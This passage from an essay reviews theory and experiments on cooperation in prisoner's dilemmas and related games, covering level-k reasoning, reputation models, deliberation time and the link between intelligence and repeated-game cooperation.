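The level-k result assumes that level-0 players use Grim. Cao (2021), in *An epistemic approach to explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes no level 0 and instead derives predictions from beliefs about rationality. A rational player defects in the last round. If she also believes that her opponent is rational, and keeps believing it unless he does something no rational player would do, she defects in the last two rounds. Each further order of belief, starting with her belief that he believes she is rational, makes defection certain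 one round earlier.

Cao proves that any pattern of play is possible before those final rounds, provided that the players could hold a wide enough range of beliefs. A player will defect if he expects the other to forgive it and cooperate if he expects retaliation. The growing block of defection at the end is therefore fairly robust, but the unbroken cooperation before it comes from assuming a level-0 player who punishes defection.

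Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson found a way for players with no limit on their reasoning to cooperate. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat. Row is in fact an ordinary player who wants the highest payoff. With the payoffs above and a 10% chance, the argument runs like this:

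- If Row ever makes a move that tit-for-tat wouldn't make, Column learns what she is. Backward induction then takes over, and both defect until the end.
- Until that happens, Column has a reason to cooperate. Suppose ten rounds remain and he cooperates until Row first defects. If she really is a tit-for-tat player, he earns 20 points more than from mutual defection. If she isn't, he loses at most 1 point, once. On average he gains at least 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1.
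- Row can foresee this. Defecting on a cooperator earns her 2 extra points now and destroys a reputation that could earn her 2 extra points in many later rounds. If enough rounds remain, she does better by imitating tit-for-tat.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on Column's doubt but not on the length of the game. If we exclude every equilibrium for which another is better for one player and no worse for the other, their formula implies that the players in this example cooperate at least until 63 rounds remain. In a thousand-round game, they therefore cooperate for at least the first 937 rounds.

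The formula guarantees no cooperation in a ten-round game, but it is loose, as the paper acknowledges. Even if Column were certain of facing tit-for-tat, the formula would allow him to defect in the last nine rounds, when in fact he would defect only in the last.

Column doesn't even need to have the doubt himself. Suppose he knows that Row is an ordinary player, but Row isn't sure that he knows. She imitates tit-for-tat to try to deceive him, and he plays along because he benefits too. Now suppose Row knows that he knows, but Column isn't sure that she does. She still acts as if she were trying to deceive him, he still acts deceived, and they cooperate until near the end. Kreps and colleagues show that the chain can continue for any number of steps. The players defect from the start only if it is common knowledge that Row is ordinary (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so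 on forever). A player who tracks several layers of belief can thus have a better reason to cooperate than one who considers only that neither player is a reciprocator.

Doubt about preferences produces cooperation less reliably. If each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, the players cooperate until the last few rounds in one equilibrium but not in others. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout.

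The possible tit-for-tat player has much the same role here as level 0 has in level-k reasoning. Levin and Zhang stress that Kreps and colleagues need only a tiny probability of such a player, whereas limited-reasoning models usually assume a large one. They also stress that Kreps and colleagues must choose a different special player for each game, such as a monopolist who always fights new competitors in a game about market entry. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, tested the reputation model directly on people, and the model appeared to predict their play well.

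### An uncertain end

Doubt about when the game ends can also keep cooperation from unravelling. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is possible in equilibrium if the number of rounds is even very slightly short of common knowledge. Deeper reasoning has a different effect when the game is repeated indefinitely.

This example uses T = 50, S = 12 and P = 25 from Gill and Rosokha's experiment, in which R was 32, 40 or 48. After each round, there is a 75% chance of another. In this example, a level-0 player is equally likely to pick Always Defect, Grim or tit-for-tat, and higher-level players choose among the same three plans.

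Each plan's value here is its average payoff per round. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, the first round gets a quarter of the weight and all later rounds together get three-quarters. Against Grim, Always Defect earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each later round, so its average is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 25 = 31.25.

| Level-1 player's plan | Against Always Defect | Against Grim or tit-for-tat | Average against level 0 |
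|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 25 | 31.25 | 29.2 |
| Grim, R = 32 | 21.75 | 32 | 28.6 |
| Grim, R = 40 | 21.75 | 40 | 33.9 |

Tit-for-tat earns the same as Grim against all three. With R = 32, the level-1 player chooses Always Defect. The level-2 player expects this and also defects, because defecting earns her 25 rather than 21.75. Every higher level defects too. With R = 40, the level-1 player chooses Grim or tit-for-tat. The level-2 player then cooperates, because cooperating earns her 40 rather than 31.25, and so does every higher level.

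Joint cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in each case. Cooperation is an equilibrium even with R = 32, because a player who faces Grim earns 32 by cooperating and 31.25 by always defecting. When players choose plans for the whole game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, so further steps of reasoning reinforce the choice made at the first step.

The first step depends on how likely the player thinks it is that her partner is a reciprocator. Cooperating is the better choice if that chance is above 81% with R = 32, or above 27% with R = 40. Under the assumed level 0 the chance is 67%, so cooperating is better at R = 40 but not at R = 32. If five of six equally likely level-0 plans were reciprocating ones, the chance would be 83%, and every higher level would cooperate at R = 32 as well. Gill and Rosokha mention earlier work by Castagnetti and Proto that starts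 from the same three plans and uses payoffs that make cooperating the better choice, so only level-0 players choose Always Defect.

The swings can return when players have more plans to choose from. With Gill and Rosokha's ten plans and R = 48, the best response to an even mixture is a lenient Grim, which starts defecting only after two defections in a row. A level-2 player who is certain of facing lenient Grim can defect in round 1 and cooperate afterwards. She earns 50 and then 48 in every later round, slightly more than if she had cooperated from the start. A level-3 player's best response to her is to cooperate from the start and overlook that one defection, which lets a level-4 player defect once without being punished. The gain averages only half a point per round, well within the errors that Gill and Rosokha allow their level-1 and level-2 players. Still, the absence of swings with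 three plans is partly due to the short list.

### Single moves or whole plans

In all these calculations, a player can reason about plans, and so about how the other player will react to her. Gill and Rosokha say that most earlier research on repeated games instead applied level-k to the move in each round. A player who reasons about one move at a time treats the other's later moves as fixed, so at level 1 and above she defects in every round, whether R is 32 or 40 and whether or not she knows when the game will end.

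A player who defects in every round of the ten-round game is therefore at level 1 if the researcher counts steps over moves, but at level 10 if the researcher counts steps over plans that start from Grim. Two studies of the same players could report opposite relationships between depth and cooperation only because they count steps differently.

The first calculations over whole strategies were for computer agents. In *Communication, credibility and negotiation using a cognitive hierarchy model*, Wunder, Littman and Stone (2009) worked out higher-order best responses in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared the game without messages to a version in which agents could send non-binding promises and threats.

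Once an agent thought it likely enough that its opponents were sufficiently sophisticated, its best policy was to state its intentions truthfully and to expect the same from others. It still probed aggressively for weaknesses it could exploit. Non-binding messages improved the agents' overall performance. As in the reputation argument, the result depends on which opponents the agent expects to meet, and an extra step of reasoning doesn't simply make it defect one round earlier.

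### When players take turns

In the games so far, both players move at the same time in each round. In the centipede game they take turns, and each can end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Ho and Su describe a four-stage version in which the pot starts at $5 and doubles whenever a player passes. The player who ends the game by taking gets 80% of the pot.

| Game ends when | Player A gets | Player B gets |
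|---|---|---|
| A takes at stage 1 | $4 | $1 |
| B takes at stage 2 | $2 | $8 |
| A takes at stage 3 | $16 | $4 |
| B takes at stage 4 | $8 | $32 |
| Nobody takes | $64 | $16 |

Under backward induction, A takes the $4 at once. In Ho and Su's level-k version, a level-0 player always passes. A level-1 B takes at stage 4, a level-2 A takes at stage 3, a level-3 B takes at stage 2, and a level-4 A takes at stage 1. Because the players alternate, a given player's behavior changes only at every second level. A level-3 A, for instance, plays like a level-2 A.

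Because the pot grows quickly, passing can be worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the opponent is naive. At stage 3, A can take $16, or she can pass and get $64 if B passes and $8 if he takes. Passing is better if B passes more than one time in seven. In a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, every player believes that at least 22% of opponents are at level 0 and always pass. A players at every level would then always pass, and every game would reach the last stage.

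People mostly stop in the middle. In the experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey that Ho and Su reanalyse, about 6% of players ended the game at the first stage. Ho and Su can explain stopping in the middle by assuming that nobody plays level 0 and that each player starts out certain of the other's level. They estimate that 27% of the Caltech students are at level 1, 35% at level 2, 23% at level 3 and the rest higher. A reputation model in the style of Kreps and colleagues fits worse because no single share of players who always pass would make stopping most common in the middle of both the four-stage game and a six-stage one. But Ho and Su's model still has to treat about 29% of outcomes in the Caltech data as random errors.

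Taking turns raises another problem for level-k theory, because a player may see a move mid-game that she had ruled out. Suppose B is a level-5 player who believes A is level 4 and so expects her to take at stage 1, but she passes. In Ho and Su's model, B revises his beliefs only between games. In Schipper and Zhou's *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2024), he revises them immediately. He now assigns A the highest level below his own that fits her move, which is level 3. At that level, A would take at stage 3, so B takes at stage 2.

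Schipper and Zhou contrast this with a model by Lin and Palfrey, in which B assigns probabilities to A's possible levels and updates them as the game goes on. If he then thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that A will pass again, he should pass, hoping to take $32 at stage 4. So two players who reason to the same depth can respond to the same surprising move in opposite ways, depending on how they explain it. Ho and Su left learning within a game out of their model partly because it would make the second player pass more often than people generally do.

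Levin and Zhang fitted their own model to data from centipede games played by students and chess players. By their estimates, players thought a naive opponent was most likely when all the players were students, less likely when a student played a chess player, and least likely when all the players were chess players.

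## Do people cooperate less when they think longer?

Few people reach the higher levels worked out above. When the target in Nagel's guessing game was two-thirds of the average, almost half of the first guesses were close to 33 or 22, which are one and two steps down from 50. At most a tenth of her players took three or more steps, and nobody guessed 0.

Her groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. The guesses fell from round to round, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps if each round's steps are counted from the previous round's average. On that measure, the guesses fell because players started from a lower number, not because they reasoned further.

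Camerer and colleagues fitted their cognitive hierarchy model to 24 sets of guessing-game data. The average number of steps, τ, had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30 across the 24, but it varied a lot between groups of people:

| Players | Average guess | Estimated average steps (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| People aged about 80 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
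| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Some of these samples are tiny (16 economics PhDs and 20 chief executives), so small differences between rows mean little. In 60 games of other kinds, the median estimate was 1.55. If the average is 1.5, about 22% of people are at level 0 and 19% are at level 3 or above.

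A low guess doesn't prove that someone reasoned in steps, since she may have used another rule or recognised the puzzle. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game in which other rules are less tempting. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

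Of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18, 32% for 17 and only 20% for any of the six lower numbers. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be for 15 or 16, but only 7% were. Afterwards the students had to explain their choices, which they hadn't expected. Almost all of those who chose 17, 18 or 19 described this kind of stepwise reasoning, while those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed.

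Arad and Rubinstein also wanted to keep social motives out of the 11–20 game. In the traveler's dilemma, a kind player might hold back because undercutting the other player costs that player money. Undercutting in the 11–20 game doesn't reduce the other player's payoff, so the game is a good measure of depth but can't show whether deeper players are less cooperative.

### People choose how far to think

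All these estimates come from particular games with particular stakes. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, argue that people behave as if they keep reasoning only while the value of another step outweighs the effort it takes. That value depends on the payoffs, while the effort varies from person to person.

That limit is how far she understands the game, but she may play at a lower level. Suppose she can reason through five steps and thinks her opponent can reason through three. She then plays at level 4, one above him. If she also thinks that he sees her as a level-1 player, she expects him to play at level 2, so she plays at level 3. She plays at her own limit against someone she considers cleverer than herself.

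Alaoui and Penta tested this on 120 students in Barcelona with a version of the 11–20 game that also paid 10 extra tokens to players who tied. They labelled some students by subject, as "math and sciences" or "humanities", and others by their score on a reasoning test, as "high" or "low". The students knew their opponent's label, and the bonus for undercutting by one was either 20 or 80 tokens. These were the average requests, where a lower number means more steps:

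| Student's own label | Bonus 20, same label | Bonus 20, other label | Bonus 80, same label | Bonus 80, other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences or high score | 17.3 | 17.7 | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| Humanities or low score | 16.9 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

The larger bonus led to more steps in every comparison. The effect of the opponent's label was weaker. With the small bonus, science and high-scoring students took slightly fewer steps against the other group, though the difference was only marginally significant. The difference was clearer when they faced a number that a student from the other group had chosen for playing against someone in that same group, which raised their average request to 18.0. With the large bonus, the labels made no clear difference.

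The students with the supposedly weaker labels made lower requests throughout, which the usual method counts as deeper reasoning. The other students may have been able to reason further but seen no point in it. In any case, a level of reasoning inferred from one game is a poor measure of ability.

If people reason more deeply when the stakes are higher, higher stakes could reduce cooperation. Alaoui and Penta suggest this as one explanation for why people claimed so much less under the larger penalty in Goeree and Holt's traveler's dilemma. If players start from 300, the first step of reasoning can gain them at most 8 when the penalty is 5, but up to 358 when it is 180. However, going from 300 to the lowest claim, 180, a dollar at a time takes 120 steps, and Arad and Rubinstein's students rarely took more than three. The more plausible explanation is still that people reasoned one step from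 random claims, which Alaoui and Penta's theory also allows.

### Deciding in ten seconds

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reports ten studies on whether deliberation makes people less generous. Li and Shirado borrowed its title for their study of language models. In the best-known design, strangers played a single public goods game in anonymous groups of four. Some had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. In the experiment that other laboratories later repeated, among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their money than the delayed ones.

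Rand and his colleagues explained this by habit. In daily life people mostly deal with the same people repeatedly, so cooperating tends to benefit them and becomes their automatic response. They bring this habit into the laboratory, but with time to reflect, they notice that nobody will know what they did or be able to reciprocate, and some keep the money. In level-k terms, the hurried player is at level 0 and cooperates by default, and reflection moves her to level 1.

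The habit needn't involve any thought about the other players. *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation* (Landes, Howe and Kashima, 2021) compares it with another reported rule of thumb, in which people give half of what they have regardless of the incentives.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment under a plan that they had registered in advance. Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen of Erasmus University Rotterdam had proposed the project. The results, published as *Registered replication report* (2017), depend almost entirely on whom one counts. The table shows how many percentage points more the hurried group contributed:

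| Participants counted | Original experiment | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |

In the replications, about 66% of the hurried participants exceeded the 10-second limit, while 7.5% of the delayed participants answered too early. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that time pressure had little or no effect on cooperation when the analysis included the people who had missed the limit.

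Leaving these people out can create a gap between the groups even when time pressure has no effect. Suppose a third of people are naturally quick and give 60% of their money, and the rest are slow and give 45%, so the hurried and delayed groups both average 50%. If the researcher drops everyone who missed the 10-second limit, only the quick third remain in the hurried group, and they give 60%. The delayed group loses almost nobody and still gives 50%. This 10-point gap is about the size of the one in the replications.

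There is a reasonable argument for excluding participants who ignored the time limit, since they didn't decide under time pressure and including them dilutes any real effect. But if pressure raised contributions by 10 points in the third who complied and did nothing to the others, the full groups should still have differed by about 3.5 points. The replications found no such difference. *Registered replication report* concludes that the results with and without these participants, taken together, fit selection bias and no causal effect of time pressure. I think that is the better reading, although the original data still show a gap of 8.6 points with everyone included. Selection can't explain that gap, but chance might.

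Besides imposing time pressure, researchers have discouraged deliberation by giving people a distracting task, tiring them out beforehand, or telling them to trust their feelings. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand combined 67 studies and found that encouraging intuition increased cooperation by 17.3% in games where cooperating couldn't raise a player's own earnings. He found no significant difference in games where it could, as the habit theory predicts.

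Kvarven, Strømland, Wollbrant and colleagues found a much smaller overall effect in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020), which covers 82 experiments and over 29,000 people. They could detect no effect once they excluded six experiments that had asked people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Telling people to follow their emotions may also hint at what the experimenter hopes to see, so those six experiments are weak support for a theory about automatic habits.

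Thinking time could still affect some people even if the average effect is close to zero. Landes and colleagues mention later research suggesting that only people who already care about others cooperate more when they act on intuition. This claim is narrower than the original one and, if true, would make people's preferences matter at least as much as their thinking time.

### What a slow answer means

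Even a reliable link between time and cooperation would not show how many steps of reasoning people had taken. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, timed 128 students in Cologne as they played the guessing game and several versions of the 11–20 game. In the guessing game, each additional level of reasoning was associated with about five more seconds of thought. This is decent evidence that the levels describe something people actually do. But the link was clear only among students who did well on a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Among the others it was small and not significant, perhaps because some had guessed at random and happened to pick a number that matched a high level of reasoning.

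Longer decision times don't always mean deeper reasoning. When Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier doubled the bonus in the 11–20 game from 20 to 40 points, the average level in the main version rose from 1.51 to 1.71, yet the students decided faster. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier favour the explanation that people choose slowly between options of similar value and quickly when one is much better. On this account, a larger bonus makes each step of reasoning more clearly worthwhile, so people take each step faster and can complete more steps in less total time.

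A choice that counts as level 0 can also be slow. In the main version, students who took the sure 20 needed about two seconds more than the trend across the other levels implied. This is less surprising given that a typical reason Arad and Rubinstein's students wrote for asking for 20 was that the chance of being exactly one below the other player was too small to be worth pursuing. A student who reasons this way has thought about her opponent, even though level 0 is meant to describe players who have not.

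In a social dilemma, the time people take to choose may reflect how undecided they are. People committed to cooperating or to free-riding can answer quickly, while someone who finds the two options about equally attractive will be slow whichever she picks. If free-riding earns only a little more than cooperating, most of the quick answers will probably be cooperative, and if it earns a lot more, most will probably be selfish. An experimenter could therefore make cooperation look fast or slow just by changing the payoffs.

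Mistakes can also look like generosity. In a standard public goods game, the selfish choice is to give nothing, so a selfish player who misreads the rules can err only by giving too much. If she picks an amount at random, she gives half her money on average. Hurried people presumably make more of these mistakes.

Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund separated mistakes from generosity in *Error-prone inference from response time* (2018). They changed the payoffs so that the most profitable contribution was somewhere between nothing and everything. Fast players gave more than slow ones when that contribution was below the middle of the range, and less when it was above. Intuitive generosity would lead fast players to give more in both cases, while careless answers would be nearer the middle in both, as the fast players' contributions were.

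Time pressure doesn't necessarily reduce people to level 0 either. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier describe an experiment by Spiliopoulos and colleagues in which time pressure led people to use simpler rules in games with three actions per player. This was mainly because a larger share of them played at level 1. A selfish level-1 player already defects in a single prisoner's dilemma, so if hurrying moves people from level 2 to level 1, theory predicts no change in that game. It does predict a change in snowdrift, but these public goods experiments couldn't have detected it.

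### Depth and cooperation in the same person

A direct test would measure a person's level of reasoning in one task and her cooperation in another, because inferring both from the same choice is circular. In the traveler's dilemma, a researcher who assumes that everyone starts from the highest claim will classify people who claim less as deeper reasoners, and so will always find that deeper reasoners claim less. An experiment could instead use the 11–20 game to find each person's level, then have her play a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a snowdrift game once each, and separately measure how much she cares about others. None of the experiments described above did this. The best-known work linking intelligence to cooperation mostly uses repeated games, where cooperating can be the profitable choice.

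Polonio, Di Guida and Coricelli came fairly close to answering this question in *Strategic sophistication and attention in games* (2015). They tracked participants' eye movements in one-shot games, grouped participants by which payoffs they looked at in one class of games, and used the groups to predict their choices in other classes. Some participants seemed to depart from equilibrium because their reasoning was limited, and others because of social motives.

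Landes and colleagues ran four studies, with 962 participants, on levels of reasoning and cooperation in two-player mixed-motive games. They defined the levels differently from level-k theory. A level-0 player does not try to work out the other player's intentions from the situation. A level-1 player takes the other player's signals at face value, and a level-2 player also considers whether that player is reliable or what the payoffs give them an incentive to do. Participants used strategies from all three levels.

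In a stag hunt, a level-1 hunter who sees her partner look towards the stag goes after it. A level-2 hunter also considers that he might be trying to send her after the stag alone so that he can have the hare. If she trusts him, she still hunts the stag, but if she doesn't, she goes for the hare. The extra reasoning can therefore reduce cooperation or leave it unchanged.

The remaining evidence on standard level-k reasoning concerns group size. Camerer and colleagues note that larger groups in stag hunt experiments more often reach the worse outcome, as their model predicts. This supports the idea that people think about how likely the others are to join in, but it doesn't compare shallow with deep thinkers.

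The closest evidence for snowdrift comes from market entry games, where a player also wants to do the opposite of what most others do. Camerer and colleagues estimate that players in these games take an average of 0.73 steps of reasoning, about half the figure for most other games. On that estimate, 48% of players are at level 0, 35% at level 1 and about 17% at level 2 or higher. Even if the second step reverses people's choices, as theory predicts, an experiment of ordinary size would include few people who take it.

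## Do people who reason better cooperate more in repeated games?

When a prisoner's dilemma is repeated, cooperating can be the most profitable choice, so people who reason well might cooperate more even if they care only about their own earnings. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* by sorting people into groups by intelligence and having the members of each group play one another.

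Proto and colleagues gave participants at the University of Warwick a test of visual patterns and had them return two days later to play repeated games. Some sessions contained only higher scorers and others only lower scorers. The researchers asked about 100 participants afterwards how they had been sorted, and only one or two guessed correctly.

In the main experiment, participants played one repeated prisoner's dilemma after another for 45 minutes, each with a new partner. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. Joint cooperation gave each player 48 points and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector got 50 and left the cooperator with 12. Defecting on a cooperator gains only 2 points in that round. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the first defector earns 23 points less in each later round than under joint cooperation, and the game lasts three more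 rounds on average.

Cooperation rates were similar in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring sessions for the first five games. They then rose to 80–90% among the higher scorers and stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. Proto and colleagues also ran sessions that mixed people of all scores. Over the first 12 games, cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the low-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, while the high-scoring sessions didn't differ significantly from the mixed ones. Most of the gap therefore came from grouping the lower scorers together.

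### How small slips add up

Proto and colleagues' main explanation is that lower scorers more often fail to carry out their own plans. Psychologists call it "goal neglect" when someone can state a rule correctly but doesn't apply it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the clearest sign is a defection right after a round in which both players cooperated, which was not the best move under any of the strategies Proto and colleagues found in their data. Only about 2.5% of choices after joint cooperation were defections, but lower scorers made more of them.

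Even a small difference in error rates can have a large effect on cooperation. If two players start by cooperating and each mistakenly defects 2% of the time after joint cooperation, they will both cooperate throughout a four-round game 89% of the time. If each mistakenly defects 8% of the time, they will do so 61% of the time. The partner usually retaliates after such a mistake, and people who have met defectors are less willing to cooperate with their next partner.

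In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) ran the same game with 214 people in Heidelberg and again found that higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate faster. A person's score didn't predict whether they cooperated in the first round, so the difference developed during play. Lower scorers more often lost track of where they were in a plan and more often simply chose the wrong action. Everyone made fewer of both mistakes with practice.

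Good reasoners can also become less forgiving. In the Heidelberg experiment, higher scorers were less likely to cooperate after a partner defected when they were in mixed groups than when they were in groups of their own. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more. When errors are common, cooperation keeps breaking down, so harsher strategies do relatively better. Lower scorers still earned more in mixed groups than in groups of their own, and higher scorers earned less.

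Players may be more forgiving if they know that an error isn't their partner's fault. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more forgiving when the experimenter randomly altered some of the players' moves. But Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less.

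*Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots. Cognitive differences predicted how close people came to the best strategy and how many errors they made, while other personal differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation. This supports the idea that cognitive ability affects how well people play more than how much they want to cooperate.

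The lower scorers at Warwick made more mistakes, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because many of them also chose a worse strategy. By the last five games, an estimated 44% of them were playing Always Defect, compared with 4% of the higher scorers. Given how the rest of their group was playing, Always Defect earned them about 29 points a round, while a reciprocating strategy such as tit-for-tat would have earned 36. Each player saw only their own partners' moves, though, so they couldn't know how common each strategy was.

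### Where the advantage vanished

Proto and colleagues also had sorted groups play other repeated games:

| Game | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Chance of another round | Higher scorers compared with lower scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | 50 | 12 | 25 | 75% | Cooperated much more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | 50 | 12 | 25 | 50% | Similar, except in one session |
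| Stag hunt | 48 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 75% | No difference |
| Snowdrift type | 48 | 52 | 12 | 10 | 75% | Reached joint cooperation more often |

In the stag hunt, a player who abandons the stag while her partner is hunting it immediately loses 23 points, so she has nothing to gain in the short term. Both groups soon settled on the stag. Higher scorers did better in the snowdrift game and the first prisoner's dilemma, where defecting brings a few points now and a loss later.

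A fifth game, the battle of the sexes, has no obvious cooperative action. The players earn nothing unless they choose different actions, and then one gets 48 and the other 25. Both groups managed to choose different actions equally often, but higher scorers more often took turns getting the 48.

A lower chance of another round makes cooperation riskier. With a 75% chance, Grim beats Always Defect if the partner is at least 16% likely to reciprocate. With a 50% chance, that threshold rises to 38%. In the last games of the shorter version, about 40% of higher scorers were using reciprocating strategies, so cooperating and defecting paid about the same. Only 23% of lower scorers were, so defecting paid more. Whether people with high ability cooperate therefore still depends on the payoffs.

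Higher scorers did not seem to be nicer, either. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. When Proto and colleagues sorted people by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round. That gap mostly disappeared with experience, while the gap between intelligence groups grew.

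Of the games in these experiments, snowdrift is the closest to the one in which theory predicts swings between levels. The snowdrift result doesn't test that prediction, though, because the game was repeated, which lets players sustain joint cooperation by threatening to defect later.

### When a computer carries out the plan

Gill and Rosokha eliminated slips by having a computer carry out the students' plans. Each of the 394 students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with randomly chosen partners, choosing one of ten plans at the start of each game. Joint cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the student's group, and the other payoffs were the same as at Warwick.

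Before the first game, students practised against themselves and spent five minutes testing plans against each other. In the first and last games, they also estimated how likely their partner was to choose each plan, and earned more for accurate estimates. Gill and Rosokha then used both the choice and the beliefs to classify each student:

- A level-1 student thinks all ten plans are about equally likely and chooses a plan that does nearly as well as possible against that mixture.
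- A level-2 student expects partners to choose plans that would suit a level-1 player, and chooses a plan that does nearly as well as possible against those.

"Nearly" means losing no more than a set share of the best available payoff. If that share is too small, almost nobody fits either level, and if it is too large, almost everybody fits both. Gill and Rosokha set the share at about 11% for the first game and 12% for the last, because those values put the most students in exactly one level.

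| | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Last game | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

They then assigned each student in the "both" column to the level that fitted her beliefs more closely. With these students included, 42% were at level 1 and 28% at level 2 in the first game, and 29% were at level 1 and 37% at level 2 in the last. The next table uses this wider classification to show how many students at each level chose a plan that starts with defection.

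| Payoff for joint cooperation (R) | Level 1, first game | Level 2, first game | Level 1, last game | Level 2, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76% | 99% | 76% | 93% |
| 40 | 32% | 53% | 14% | 50% |
| 48 | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

At R = 32, the second step made students more likely to defect. At R = 48, almost everyone at both levels opened by cooperating, and 36% of level-2 students and 15% of level-1 students chose to cooperate unconditionally in the first game. This broadly fits the earlier calculation with these payoffs, in which a second step reinforces the first. The small swing possible in theory at R = 48 didn't appear, since no level-2 student chose a plan that opens with defection.

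The middle row is less clear-cut. Against randomly chosen plans at R = 40, Always Defect earns about 11% less than the best plan on Gill and Rosokha's scale, which is right at the limit they allow. A level-2 student could therefore expect partners either to defect or to cooperate, and her best plan depends on which she expects. If the limit were slightly stricter, some of the defectors in this row would probably no longer count as level 2.

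The table also partly reflects how Gill and Rosokha define the levels. A student who chose Always Defect at R = 48 could hardly qualify for either level, because that plan is a poor response to the beliefs each level requires. Among the students who fitted neither level at R = 48, 73% chose plans that open with defection in the first game. A student's beliefs also affect the classification. One student at R = 32 chose Always Defect, as many level-2 students did, but fitted neither level because she expected half of partners to choose an unforgiving version of tit-for-tat.

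Gill and Rosokha report that higher ability predicted a higher level of reasoning in their data but didn't predict cooperation. Among students who fitted only one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a pattern test were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Students were also 22 points more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first.

This is compatible with the results from Warwick and Heidelberg. In those experiments, a lower scorer could plan to reciprocate but defect by mistake, which could set off retaliation and make later partners warier. When a computer carries out the plan without such mistakes, ability can affect cooperation only through the choice of plan. Those effects may cancel out, because a better reasoner is more likely to take the second step, which leads to more defection at R = 32 and slightly more unconditional cooperation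 at R = 48.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Gill and Rosokha didn't sort their students by ability, and sorting widened the gap at Warwick. A clearer test would sort people as Proto and colleagues did but have a computer carry out their plans. If the gap disappeared at R = 48, slips would be the likely cause.

### Creeping defection when the end is known

When players know which round is the last, better reasoning could reduce cooperation by helping them work backwards from the end. To find out whether people learn to do this, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and then ran a new one. Students at New York University played 20 or 30 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Every game lasted four rounds for some students and eight for others.

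Some earlier studies found that the first defection came earlier as players gained experience, and others found that it came later. Embrey and colleagues show that these studies had mixed up two kinds of learning.

At first, many people switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate until a chosen round, as long as their partner does too, and to defect from then on. For example, a player who plans to defect from round 5 may at first often defect sooner by mistake. As she gets better at following her plan, her first defection comes later, although the plan hasn't become more cooperative. Once people reliably follow such plans, they start to defect a little earlier to get ahead of their partners.

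In the eight-round game with payoffs that favoured cooperation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% while last-round cooperation fell. The decline spread slowly to earlier rounds but hadn't reached the first after 30 games. Simulations by Embrey and colleagues suggest that with payoffs like these, substantial cooperation could survive much longer.

People usually cooperate more in longer games, and they seem to do so mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating. Another common explanation is that working backwards through more rounds is harder. Embrey and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing an eight-round game with harsh payoffs to a four-round game with milder ones. They chose the payoffs so that, in both games, Grim does as well as Always Defect if the partner is about 41% likely to play Grim. If the explanation were right, people should have cooperated more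 in the eight-round game, but first-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both, with no significant difference.

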